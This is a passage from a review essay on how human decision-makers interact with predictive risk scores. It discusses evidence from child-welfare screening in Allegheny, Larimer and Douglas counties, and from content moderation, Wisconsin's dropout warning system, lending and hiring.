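A threshold of 15 produces an unusually large gap, but the workers' gap was smaller than the score's at every threshold from 10 to 20. Most of the workers interviewed believed the tool gave too high a score to families who had a lot of contact with public agencies. Some also tried to allow for racial bias in who gets reported. A supervisor who heard about the smaller gap called it "not the intention, just the outcome".

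But almost any kind of disagreement with the score would have narrowed the gap. The workers' decisions differed from those based on the score alone for about 36 percent of the children. Reversing a random 36 percent of the score-based decisions would have cut the gap to about 6 points, lower than the 9 that workers produced. The interviews make it plausible that some workers were correcting for bias, but the smaller gap does not prove it. A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer, since a difference in need could justify some difference in screening, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They also acknowledge that the score predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than workers did.

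Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They instead studied how the tool changed the gap in workers' own decisions, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Two of the three researchers built the tool and disclose that they still work with the county on other projects.

Before they had the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The researchers estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among reports scoring 18 to 20, it reduced a 9.2-point gap by 6 points. The gap shrank partly because workers investigated more high-risk white families. The two studies are compatible because workers using the tool can have a smaller racial gap than either the score alone or workers without the tool.

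The estimate assumes that screening rates for Black and white children would have moved in parallel without the tool. In yearly estimates, the overall gap fell sharply when the county introduced the tool and then partly returned, but the reduction among the highest-scoring reports lasted. In its 2024 review, the county cited an earlier version of this research, in which the tool closed 83 percent of the gap for the highest-risk reports, compared with 65 percent in the published version.

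Other evaluations are less clear. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's evaluation for the county, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), found that the tool narrowed the racial gap in screening but possibly widened the gap in accuracy. In their second evaluation, summarised in Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), the gap in investigations shrank by 32 percent, but the change was not statistically significant. The later period also included the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic.

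Effects may also differ outside Allegheny County. Eiermann's *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* examined more than a million investigations in 121 American counties. Predictive tools reduced confirmed maltreatment findings among Black and Hispanic children but increased them among high-risk children.

### Evaluations of the default for high scores

The default seems to account for much of the tool's effect. The chance that workers would screen in a report was only 2 percentage points higher from October 2019 to March 2021 than before the county introduced the tool. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) attributes the rise to reports that fell under the default.

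Rittenhouse and colleagues judged whether the extra investigations were worthwhile by counting missed cases, meaning reports that workers screened out and in which a child entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of reports involving only white children, and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of those involving Black children. The decline came from reports with the highest scores, but more investigations of those reports also ended without a foster care placement, while fewer did at lower scores.

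The researchers conclude that children of both races probably benefited, because a missed case is likely to do more harm than an unnecessary investigation. But they measure success mainly by foster care placement, the event the model predicts, and this measure favours the tool even if some removals were mistaken. As a further check, they counted investigations that confirmed no allegation, and these became less common at every level of risk.

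Health records offer a more independent test. In *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey compared children just above and just below the threshold for a default investigation. The two groups should be nearly alike, except that children above the threshold are more likely to be investigated, so a sudden difference in later health at the threshold is probably an effect of investigating.

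Children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the two months after the report. Their parents were also more likely to go to jail. The researchers attribute the health improvements to the investigation itself rather than to foster care or a parent's arrest. Frightened parents may instead have avoided taking injured children to hospital, although the increase in preventive care suggests that families were not avoiding doctors in general.

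This is evidence about the benefit of acting, which a risk score does not measure. It applies only to families near the threshold, and it can't show whether supervisors were right to override the default in particular cases. It also can't establish how many jailed parents a county should accept in return for fewer injured children.

### Disputes over the tool's design

Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues (2023) examined the tool on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group in *The Devil is in the Details*. The county gave them model weights and data on past cases. They argue that several choices the developers treated as technical were policy decisions.

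One of these choices was to judge a household by its highest-scoring child. Suppose a caller reports possible neglect of a five-year-old who scores 5, and the child's 10-year-old brother scores 10 and 15-year-old sister scores 18. The sister's score makes the household "high-risk," and the screener sees only that label. In the county's data, individual scores had fairly similar distributions for Black and other families, except at the two extremes. When the researchers applied the household rule, 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of the others were high-risk. Differences in the number of children did not explain this gap. The county says it scores every child because staff must assess every child on a report, a policy older than the tool.

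The researchers also objected to inputs from the justice system and behavioural health services. Among reports involving Black households, 27 percent included someone who had been in the juvenile probation system, compared with 9 percent of other reports. Retraining the model without juvenile probation data lowered its AUC only from 0.739 to 0.737, but reduced the share of affected families labelled high-risk by more than 10 percent. The researchers also found people whose records differed only in that one had an alleged perpetrator with a history of behavioural health care, which raised the score by up to three points. Families who pay for private treatment do not appear in these behavioural health records.

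Some inputs record whether a person has *ever* been in the county jail or eligible for certain public benefits, so parents cannot change them. According to the data analysis group HRDAG (2023), an Associated Press investigation quoted the researchers' charge that such inputs cast "permanent suspicion" on families. Removing these inputs reduced the AUC by only 0.002. In reports naming at least five people, it narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and other households that the tool recommended for investigation only slightly, from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

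The Associated Press also reported that the US Justice Department was scrutinising the tool (cited in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, 2024). Oregon stopped using a screening algorithm and California dropped its plans for one, partly because of concerns about racial effects.

Gerchick and colleagues twice asked the county to comment on their findings and had no response by the time they published. The county had already said that receiving public benefits was associated with lower scores for 45 percent of families. A supervisor told Cheng and colleagues that poor families could still score higher because of other records they are more likely to have. In its 2024 review, the county attributed part of the controversy to fear of a mysterious "black box". It also discussed a study in which parents, lawyers and social workers worried that predictive tools would extend surveillance and perpetuate racism.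 The county said these concerns did not appear justified, citing evidence that its tool had narrowed racial gaps.

That evidence compares staff who have the tool with staff who do not, so it cannot show whether the county needs the disputed inputs. Allegheny County DHS (2019) also appealed to accuracy, agreeing in its reply to an ethical review that it would be ethically troubling not to use the most accurate measure of risk available. This supports choosing the tool over a less accurate alternative, but a difference of 0.002 in AUC is a weak reason to keep using a parent's old jail record.

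## Randomised trials of screening scores in Colorado

The Allegheny County evaluations compare one period with another, or families just above a threshold with families just below it. Two trials in Colorado instead randomised which reports hotline teams would discuss with a score. Grimon and Mills ran one in a county that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies as Larimer County, and Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran the other in Douglas County.

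### How the Larimer County trial worked

From November 2020 to March 2022, a computer assigned each household to one of two groups the first time it was reported. Teams handled both groups in nearly the same way. They entered the report's number into the tool, which displayed the children's scores for only one group. A household kept its assignment if it was reported again, so the trial compares having the score throughout with not having it at all. The analysis covers 4,681 children named on 2,832 reports. The teams' notes mention a score for at least 73 percent of the children who had one available, so staff usually looked at it.

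The score predicted foster care. Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which the model's developers did not have, to find out whether children were any safer. They counted six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the report because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit, for instance to treat an old condition.

They then combined the six counts into a harm index. For child $i$, it is

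$$H_i = \frac{1}{s}\cdot\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{y_{ik}-\bar{y}_k}{s_k},$$

where $y_{ik}$ is the child's number of visits of type $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation among children whose teams had no score. Dividing by $s$ gives the whole index a standard deviation of 1 in that group. Each type of visit has the same weight however rare it is, so one visit that a doctor codes as maltreatment raises the index far more than one ordinary emergency visit.

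### Effects on hospital visits

Access to the score lowered the harm index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than children who did not.

| Type of visit | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
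| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Related to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Coded as maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The 21 percent fall in injuries is the estimate for the full sample. The paper's abstract gives 29 percent, and an earlier summary in the American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024) gave 32 percent.

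The improvement was largest among the children who fared worst. Among children whose teams did not have the score, 1.5 percent were in the top 1 percent of the harm index for the whole trial. Access to the score cut that share by 60 percent, which means roughly 20 fewer children with extreme harm. The average fall of 0.05 standard deviations across the 2,583 children whose teams had the score adds up to about 129 standard deviations. Twenty children could account for that total if each would otherwise have been six or seven standard deviations higher on the index, and children in the top group were between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the mean. A small number of families may therefore have produced the main result. The researchers' estimate of public savings, $1.25 million against about $280,000 to develop and run the tool for two years, also assumes 20 fewer maltreated children.

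The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so families do not seem to have stopped going to hospital. In 11 percent of the cases assigned to the score, staff looked for it but the tool could not display it. Those children fared about the same as children in the comparison group, as would be expected if the score made the difference.

An evaluation based on foster care, the event the model predicts, would have found no effect. The trial detected no change in removals, although it was too small to detect even a large one. It also found no clear change in repeat reports. Reports from the police, whose allegations investigators often confirm, fell by 12.5 percent, and reports from educators rose by 7.6 percent. Either change could easily be due to chance.

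### Better choices without following the score

Teams investigated about 30 percent of children, with or without the score. They investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at almost the same rate, and having the score barely changed this. The 2024 summary had reported that staff with the score investigated more low-scoring children and fewer high-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills later found that this pattern came from 544 children whose reports had gone to overflow meetings where staff did not use the tool, and removed those children from the analysis.

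Harm can still fall if teams investigate the same number of families at each score but choose better among them. Suppose two households both score 17 and the team has time to investigate only one. In the first, the long history concerns a father who has since moved out. In the second, a man with a similar history has just moved in. A team busy piecing together old records might pick the first household. If the score summarises those records, the team has more time to ask who lives with the children now and might pick the second.

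Grimon and Mills describe this as a reduction in noise. In their model, a team perceives a child's true risk $r$ with some random error $\varepsilon$. If the team makes the best use of what it perceives, its average squared error is

$$\frac{V(r)\,V(\varepsilon)}{V(r)+V(\varepsilon)},$$

where $V$ is variance. If both variances are 1, the error is 0.5, and halving the noise reduces it to 0.33. The formula shows why clearer information would help, but whether the score made the teams' information clearer is a question for the data.

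The researchers' main test covers the children whom teams screened out. Suppose each group contains 100 children, 10 of whom will be injured if nobody visits, and that visits prevent half of these injuries. Each team investigates 30 children.

| | Team without the score | Team with the score |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk children investigated | 4 | 6 |
| Injuries among investigated children | 2 | 3 |
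| Injuries among screened-out children | 6 | 4 |
| All injuries | 8 | 7 |

Randomisation makes the two groups equally risky at the start. The agency did not investigate screened-out children, so if fewer of them came to harm in one group, the team there must have been better at recognising which children were safe. The harm index of screened-out children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, a result significant only at the 10 percent level. Some screened-out families received voluntary services, but the researchers found no sign that the score changed how many did.

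Investigators found injuries on 6 percent of the children whom teams screened in without the score and about 11 percent of those screened in with it. The investigators did not receive the score, so it probably did not make them look harder for injuries. Among children with scores of 16 to 20, teams with the score were also more likely to screen in those who had recently been to hospital, although the teams could not see medical records.

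### What changed in the discussions

The teams' notes suggest how their choices improved. With the score, the share of discussions that mentioned siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points from 59 percent (p = 0.059). The share that used words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", rose by 4.3 points from 65 percent (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills infer from these figures that the score drew attention to matters it did not cover. But the list of time words includes many for past events, so part of that increase could come from teams discussing the history behind the score.

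The score reduced harm mainly in complicated cases. The researchers used three signs of complexity. The harm index fell by about 0.10 standard deviations in cases whose notes expressed uncertainty, 0.11 in cases discussed for at least 15 minutes, and 0.32 in cases with a recent hospital visit of a kind linked to maltreatment. In cases without a given sign, the score had almost no effect on harm.

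This fits the idea that a summary of the records frees staff to think about harder questions. However, children with a recent hospital visit had much more harm to prevent, which could explain part of their larger improvement. The trial also cannot rule out a simpler explanation for all these results, that seeing any score, whatever the number, reminded teams to consider a family's history.

### Evidence that staff consider the benefit of a visit

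Grimon and Mills suggest that Larimer County's teams chose which children to investigate partly by the expected effect of an investigation, which could be one reason why they did not favour high-scoring children. Many of these children already had open cases. Within the previous year, the agency had investigated 30 percent of those with the highest score, so it might have learned little from another visit.

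The Douglas County transcripts that Wildeman analysed contain some of this reasoning. In four cases, staff justified screening out a report by saying that the family was already in contact with social workers or that a parent had been referred to a substance abuse counsellor. In another case, they dismissed a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns behind it.

Neither study measured how much each family would have benefited from a visit, so the results cannot show whether staff judged that benefit correctly. Colorado's rules allow staff to deal with a new concern as part of an assessment already under way, so some teams may have been following that procedure without weighing the benefit of a separate investigation.

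The outcomes suggest that teams with the score usually had good reasons for screening out high-scoring children. When teams had no score, the screened-out children who would have scored 20 had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. When teams could see the score, the figure was about 0.1 (p = 0.07 for the difference). Requiring staff to investigate every child who scored 20, much as Allegheny County does by default, would therefore have added little once they had the tool.

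### Comparing the teams with the score alone

The trial had no group in which decisions were based on the score alone, and Colorado law would not have allowed one. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the best result that a score-only rule could have achieved.

The researchers took the children whose teams had no score, ranked them by the score they would have had, and supposed that the agency investigated the top 30 percent. This kept the number of investigations the same. They then compared these hypothetical decisions with the real ones.

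| | Score would investigate | Score would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the recorded harm | Use the recorded harm, assuming that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation |
| **Team did not investigate** | Reduce the recorded harm by an assumed benefit, $R$ | Use the recorded harm |

For a child whom only the score would have investigated, the estimated harm is

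$$\max(y_i - R,\ \underline{H}),$$

where $y_i$ is the recorded harm index and $\underline{H}$ is its lowest possible value, for a child with no relevant hospital visits. Nobody knows the true value of $R$, so the researchers tried a range of values. Finally, they averaged the results for all four groups of children.

The method strongly favours the score because it assumes that investigations help the children whom the score adds but do nothing for the children whom it drops. Teams with the score therefore cannot do worse than teams without it, and they do better whenever $R$ is above zero.

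A rough calculation shows how much $R$ would have to achieve. The teams' decisions were almost unrelated to the score, so about 21 percent of the children should be ones the teams did not investigate but would have if they had followed the score. To match the 0.05 fall in harm that teams achieved with the tool, investigating these children would have to lower their harm index by about 0.24 on average. But 59 percent of children in the comparison group had no hospital visits, so no investigation could have lowered their index. The reduction for the others would have to be much larger.

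Grimon and Mills found that teams with the score had less harm than this best case when $R$ was below 1 standard deviation, about twice the gap between children who entered foster care and those who did not. With larger values, the results were similar. The difference between the teams and the best case was not statistically significant at any realistic value of $R$.

Complementary performance means that teams using the score do better than both teams without it and the score alone. The trial gives direct evidence for the first comparison, but the second rests on this estimate. Teams with the tool did about as well as a very generous version of the score-only rule, which suggests that they would have outperformed a realistic version, but the data are too imprecise to establish this. The abstract's claim that these comparisons "confirm" complementarity is therefore too strong.

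The comparison also covers only one model and one simple rule. A model trained on hospital visits, or one that included the allegation, might do better on its own. As an extreme case, the researchers imagined an agency that knew in advance which 30 percent of children would suffer the most harm. Even this agency would outperform the teams only if an investigation lowered the harm index by more than half a standard deviation.

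### How firm the Larimer County results are

Grimon and Mills registered the six hospital outcomes before the analysis, but not how they would combine them. They tried several alternative methods, and most gave p-values close to 0.05. When they counted each harmful visit only once, even if it fitted several categories, they found a 13 percent fall with a p-value of 0.10. The results don't depend on one particular formula, but they are all near the border of statistical significance.

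Errors in the randomisation also matter at this level of precision. The tool's developers accidentally overwrote some children's assignments, and the researchers had to exclude 238 of these children. An attempted correction moved another 80 children from the comparison group to the group with the score. It also made large groups of siblings with no mother on record more likely to get the score, which the analysis takes into account. Under the deliberately extreme assumption that all 80 children who switched had suffered the least possible harm, the estimated fall in the harm index would be 0.041 instead of 0.05, with a p-value of 0.10.

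The evidence on inequality is weaker. The estimates suggest that access to the score narrowed the gaps in harm affecting girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children by 55 to 82 percent, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, but the researchers later traced that result to a software command that could not handle their analysis correctly.

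They found a clearer change in who was investigated. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. With the tool, the gap was about 2 points. But only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. In the analysis they had registered in advance, which used the full scale from 1 to 20, the researchers found no significant change. They also estimated that using the score alone would have led the agency to investigate significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without it.

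Hospital visits are also a proxy for harm. They omit a child who is hungry or frightened but never sees a doctor, and they include accidents no parent could have prevented. But they are a stronger check than foster care records because hospitals, not the agency, record them. They don't count the distress an investigation causes a family, but the number of investigations stayed the same, so the fall in harm did not come from investigating more families.

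The county was also unusual in some respects. It was 92 percent white, richer than the national average and less inclined to investigate than most agencies. Its staff had helped design the tool and knew which information it used.

### A more modest effect in Douglas County

The Douglas County trial used a similar score but had weaker results. Wildeman reports suggestive evidence that staff with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that the score also reduced the time spent on each report by about 5 percent, and that staff relied on it less when they had better information from other sources.

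The transcripts come from 41 meetings recorded soon after the county introduced the tool. Staff spent an average of 12 minutes on each of the 207 reports, including about three on the family's history and four and a half on the new allegation. When the score agreed with their decision, the discussion ended. One member of staff dismissed a score of 12 as "a very neutral number". Staff sometimes made a game of guessing the score before opening it.

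High scores changed two decisions. In the first, a team had screened out an allegation of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led one member to argue that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the second, the team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed combining the new report with it. Only some of the 207 reports came with a score, so the share of decisions that changed, among those a score could have changed, is higher than two in 207.

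### Why the two counties may have differed

When teams saw the score could explain much of the difference. In Larimer County, teams saw it after hearing about the call and before they deliberated, so it could influence which questions they asked. Douglas County told its teams to discuss the report and reach an initial view before opening the score, and by then they had a decision to defend. Preparation also differed. Staff in Douglas County had three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials or did not know which records the model used.

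The two trials also measured different things. The Larimer County researchers found their clearest benefits in hospital records, which the Douglas County trial did not use. Larimer County showed no detectable effect on repeat reports or foster care either. In both counties, decisions to investigate were almost unrelated to the score. The transcripts can show when a score reversed a decision, but not when it prompted a useful question that led a team to a better initial decision.

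The method of randomisation in Douglas County may have obscured the tool's longer-term effects. Chance determined which teams had the score each day, so a family could be discussed without it one month and with it the next. If half of all discussions included the score, seven in eight families reported three times would have been discussed with it at least once. This makes it hard to compare families who had the tool with those who did not. It is also possible that the tool had little effect in either county and that the Larimer County result was partly luck.

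In a third trial, staff responded to the score more directly. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used a score to help decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and they found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

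These supervisors were deciding how to divide their attention among cases. A ranking by risk is easier to use for that than for deciding whether one allegation justifies an investigation. The increase in placements may have protected children in serious danger, but it also shows that a score can affect removals. Later reports may have fallen partly because more of the children were no longer living at home.

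## Content moderation, education, lending and hiring

Serious harm to a child is rare and hard to record, so even a careful trial at a hotline leaves a lot of uncertainty. Lenders learn within months whether a customer pays, and employers soon learn whether a new worker stays. Both still rely on proxies, but they have enough data for researchers to see more clearly what happens when people don't follow a model's advice.

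| Field | Target outcome (Y*) | Usual proxy (Y) | What people may know that the model does not (Z) | Can the decision affect the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Whether a comment is toxic | Annotators' ratings | The rest of the conversation, how the users know each other | No |
| Education | Whether a student needs help to finish school | Graduation on time | Trouble at home, a supportive adult | Yes, if the help works |
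| Lending | Creditworthiness | Late payment or default | The borrower's plans, family support, the story behind a lawsuit | Yes, because nobody can default on a loan they did not get |
| Hiring | Job performance | Supervisors' reviews, time in the job, past hiring decisions | Impressions from an interview | Yes, because only people who get the job can perform it |

### Content moderation

Online platforms use models to find toxic comments. Developers often train these models on labels from annotators, who read each comment and mark it toxic or acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues treat toxicity as a construct and the labels as an indirect measure of it. Developers can check the labels only against other people's judgements, and people disagree about which comments are toxic.

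Let $q$ be the share of all possible annotators who would call a comment toxic. A yes-or-no prediction about that comment can agree with at most $\max(q, 1-q)$ of them, so the highest possible average agreement with individual annotators is

$$E[\max(q,\ 1-q)].$$

Suppose everyone agrees about 70 comments out of 100, and 60 percent of people would call each of the other 30 toxic. Even the best model can then agree with individual annotators only 88 percent of the time. If the developer instead scores the same model against the majority verdict on each comment, its accuracy rises to 100 percent. Scoring it this way means treating everyone in the minority as mistaken.

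A small panel's majority verdict depends partly on chance. If three annotators rate each comment, two panels will reach different verdicts about 46 percent of the time on a comment that splits annotators 60–40. A second panel would label about 14 of the 30 disputed comments differently, so a model that matched the first panel perfectly would match the second on about 86 comments out of 100.

Larger panels make the majority verdict more stable, but 40 percent of people still disagree with it. If most people find a remark harmless and the people it is aimed at find it abusive, the platform has to decide whose judgement to train the model on, however many ratings it collects.

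Moderators may also have context that annotators lack. Earlier messages can show that an insult is a joke between friends or that a polite sentence is a threat. Suppose annotators see 100 rude comments without this context and label them all toxic, but 30 are friendly teasing. A moderator who reads the conversations, correctly leaves those 30 up and removes the other 70 will be 70 percent accurate against the annotators' labels, while a model that removes everything will be 100 percent accurate. The evaluation penalises the moderator for using context that is missing from both the labels and the model's input.

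Moderation is easier to study than child welfare in one respect, because removing a comment does not change whether it was toxic. A platform can therefore show a new panel the full conversation and ask it to judge a random sample of removed and remaining comments. It could then use the matched-pairs test that Alur and colleagues applied to emergency doctors, without having to worry, as they did, that decisions had affected the outcomes.

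### Education

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System that scored the state's public middle school students every year. It used more than 40 factors, including test scores, family income, race and the make-up of the school. Counsellors mainly used the results to decide which new ninth-graders to review first.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with records of more than 200,000 students. The system ranked them well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97 percent of the students it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those labelled moderate-risk and just under 70 percent of those labelled high-risk. Only about 11 percent of students were labelled high-risk, but judging from these figures, they made up roughly half of those who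 did not graduate on time.

To find out whether the label helped, the researchers compared students just on either side of the cutoff, as Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey did with children in Allegheny County. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each student's predicted probability of graduating, and labelled the student high-risk if the total was below 0.785. A student with a prediction of 0.754 was therefore high-risk, and one with 0.756 was moderate-risk. The effect of the label at the cutoff is

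$$\tau = E[Y(\text{high}) - Y(\text{moderate}) \mid u(x) = 0.785],$$

where $Y$ is graduation on time under each label and $u(x)$ is the prediction plus the margin.

The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. For the moderate-risk label, compared with the low-risk one, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. These estimates show no clear benefit, but they are too imprecise to rule out a valuable one. A gain of 5 points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The estimates apply only to students near the cutoffs, and the students most likely to drop out were far below them.

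Trials of other early warning systems have been similarly disappointing. Perdomo and colleagues describe one from 2014 that covered 73 schools and about 38,000 students. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions or low grades.

One likely reason is that a label helps students only if a school acts on it. The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first, but Liu and colleagues note that it never prescribed what schools should do about the scores. It also did not systematically collect data on the help students received.

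Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual scores. If a programme raises every student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, except for those already almost certain to graduate, then giving it to 100 students with a 65 percent chance produces five more graduates, as does giving it to 100 students with an 80 percent chance. Ranking these students more precisely would not increase the number who graduate. The researchers show that facts about schools and districts alone can identify a suitable group of students in Wisconsin, where five schools account for 10 percent of all dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach was also "much more actionable", since a state can direct money or training to a whole school.

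The argument depends on the programme working about equally well for all students who are not already likely to graduate. If it worked best for those most at risk of not graduating, individual scores would be more useful. Wisconsin is also highly segregated, and the researchers warn against applying their result to places as different as New York City.

Their analysis suggests that teachers' knowledge could matter most in distinguishing between students at the same school. Within a single school, the available facts about individual students were only weakly related to graduation, so the model was little help in identifying which of two classmates needed support. A teacher might know that one of them has started working nights, or that the other has a coach who phones every morning. Kennise Perry, a former student who thinks her schools probably considered her high-risk, made a similar point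 in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). She said that what separates those who make it from those who don't is the people around them.

Perry also objected that labelling students high-risk amounts to giving up on them. If the label lowered some teachers' expectations, the estimate of 4.8 points is the benefit of any extra help minus the harm from those lower expectations. The scores also differed by race. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80 percent, the predicted probability of graduating was about 0.35 for white students and about 0.6 for other students. Both figures are low enough for the high-risk label, but a counsellor who started with the lowest scores would reach the white students first.

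### Lending

Lenders face the selective labels problem, but their staff also have what economists call soft information, which is hard to record in a database. A loan officer may know, for example, that a late payment followed a dispute with a supplier, or that the borrower's son has offered to share the debt.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested whether such knowledge improves on a model. They worked with Credit2B, which scores business customers for suppliers that sell to them on credit. Its neural network predicts late payment, and the company recommends a credit limit for each customer. In November 2018, the researchers randomly gave about half of 428 suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit to reflect their "expertise and private information". The others continued to see a recommendation they could not adjust.

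Both groups could already depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18 percent more than the others did. Over the next two months, their late payments fell by 13 percent more.

This improvement came from private firms with no social media accounts. For publicly traded companies and private firms with accounts, the extra discretion made no detectable difference, presumably because the model already had plenty of information about them. The suppliers' notes suggest what they knew about the firms without accounts. For example, one supplier wrote that a customer had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start.

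When several suppliers competed for the same customer, discretion made late payment worse. But suppliers with the slider also had a 68 percent larger increase in orders, and Costello and colleagues suggest that they accepted more risk to win sales. The order data cover each supplier as a whole, so we cannot tell whether the riskier customers placed the extra orders. If they did, an evaluation based only on late payment would count a sensible commercial decision as a mistake. Rastogi and colleagues also note that bankers care about keeping good relationships with clients as well as risk.

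The trial followed outcomes for only two months. The researchers did not register their customer groups in advance, although they chose them based on earlier theory. Costello also sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company that replaced its loan officers with an AI system in 2021 and brought officers back in 2023. Regulators had capped its interest rates, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, and it wanted to lend to a wider range of small businesses. The AI system now recommends whether to lend and on what terms. An officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

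The researchers compared the profit on loans that officers approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the same loans would have earned on the AI system's terms.

| Average per loan | AI system's terms | Officers' terms |
|---|---|---|
| Amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Length of credit line | 17 months | 25 months |
| Profit (yuan) | 13,377 | 13,153 |

Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that officers raised profits on average, but their detailed results show a small loss of about 0.5 percent of the amount lent. Officers did better than the estimate on 52 percent of loans, but a few large losses pulled the average down.

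Neither result shows whether the company would earn more by following the AI system. The system had recommended rejecting 61 percent of these loans, and the company would have earned nothing on those, but the estimate uses the terms that the system attached to its rejections. The estimate also assumes that borrowers would have accepted a higher interest rate, and it omits applicants whom the system would have approved but the officers turned down.

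Officers contributed more on loans where they wrote longer notes or recorded facts such as family support, the reason for a lawsuit or a referral from an existing client. These signs of soft information were associated with an extra profit of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percent of the loan.

Conflicts of interest cost more, at roughly 0.7 to 1.1 percent. Officers did worse with borrowers from their own home town, and when they had fallen behind colleagues in the number of loans approved. They also did worse at peak hours, around public holidays, and when they asked for facts the AI system had already processed. Because the company assigns applications at random, officers dealt with borrowers from their home town only by chance, which makes favouritism a plausible explanation for the worse results with those borrowers.

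In July 2024 the company began evaluating officers partly on loan quality, including defaults. Soft information then added more profit, and conflicts of interest did less damage. But better incentives solved only part of the problem, because tiredness and distrust of the AI system did more damage than before.

Some lenders may do better by leaving decisions to an algorithm. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which an algorithm earned 10.2 percent more profit than human underwriters and had 6.8 percent fewer defaults. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones.

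This is compatible with the Credit2B result, in which people were most useful in difficult cases, because cases can be difficult for different reasons. A person who can phone the customer has an advantage when the file is nearly empty, but a model has an advantage when the file contains too many facts to weigh by hand.

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment on loan evaluations. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

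### Hiring

Employers want to know who would do a job well. Some use supervisors' reviews as the proxy, and others use their own past hiring decisions. In the second case, $Y$ is an earlier $D$, so the model learns to imitate whoever made those decisions. Coston gives the example of an Amazon recruiting tool that penalised applicants from women's colleges. An admissions algorithm at St. George's Medical School also learned from past admissions, and it screened out women and racial minorities. Her test of discriminant validity is meant to catch this kind of fault.

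In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied a test that predicts job performance from applicants' answers about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. Fifteen firms used it to fill low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated 48 percent of applicants green (high potential), 32 percent yellow and 20 percent red. Hiring managers considered the rating alongside the interview and résumé, and could choose whomever they liked.

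The main measure of success was how long people stayed in the job. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, after their firm had paid for several weeks of training. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, which let the researchers separate its effect from general trends. People hired with the test stayed about 25 percent longer.

Next, the researchers counted how often each manager overrode the test. They counted one exception for every pair in which the manager hired someone with a worse colour and left someone with a better colour unhired. They then divided by the largest number of exceptions possible in that group of applicants:

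$$\text{Exception rate} = \frac{h_Y u_G + h_R (u_G + u_Y)}{\text{maximum possible}},$$

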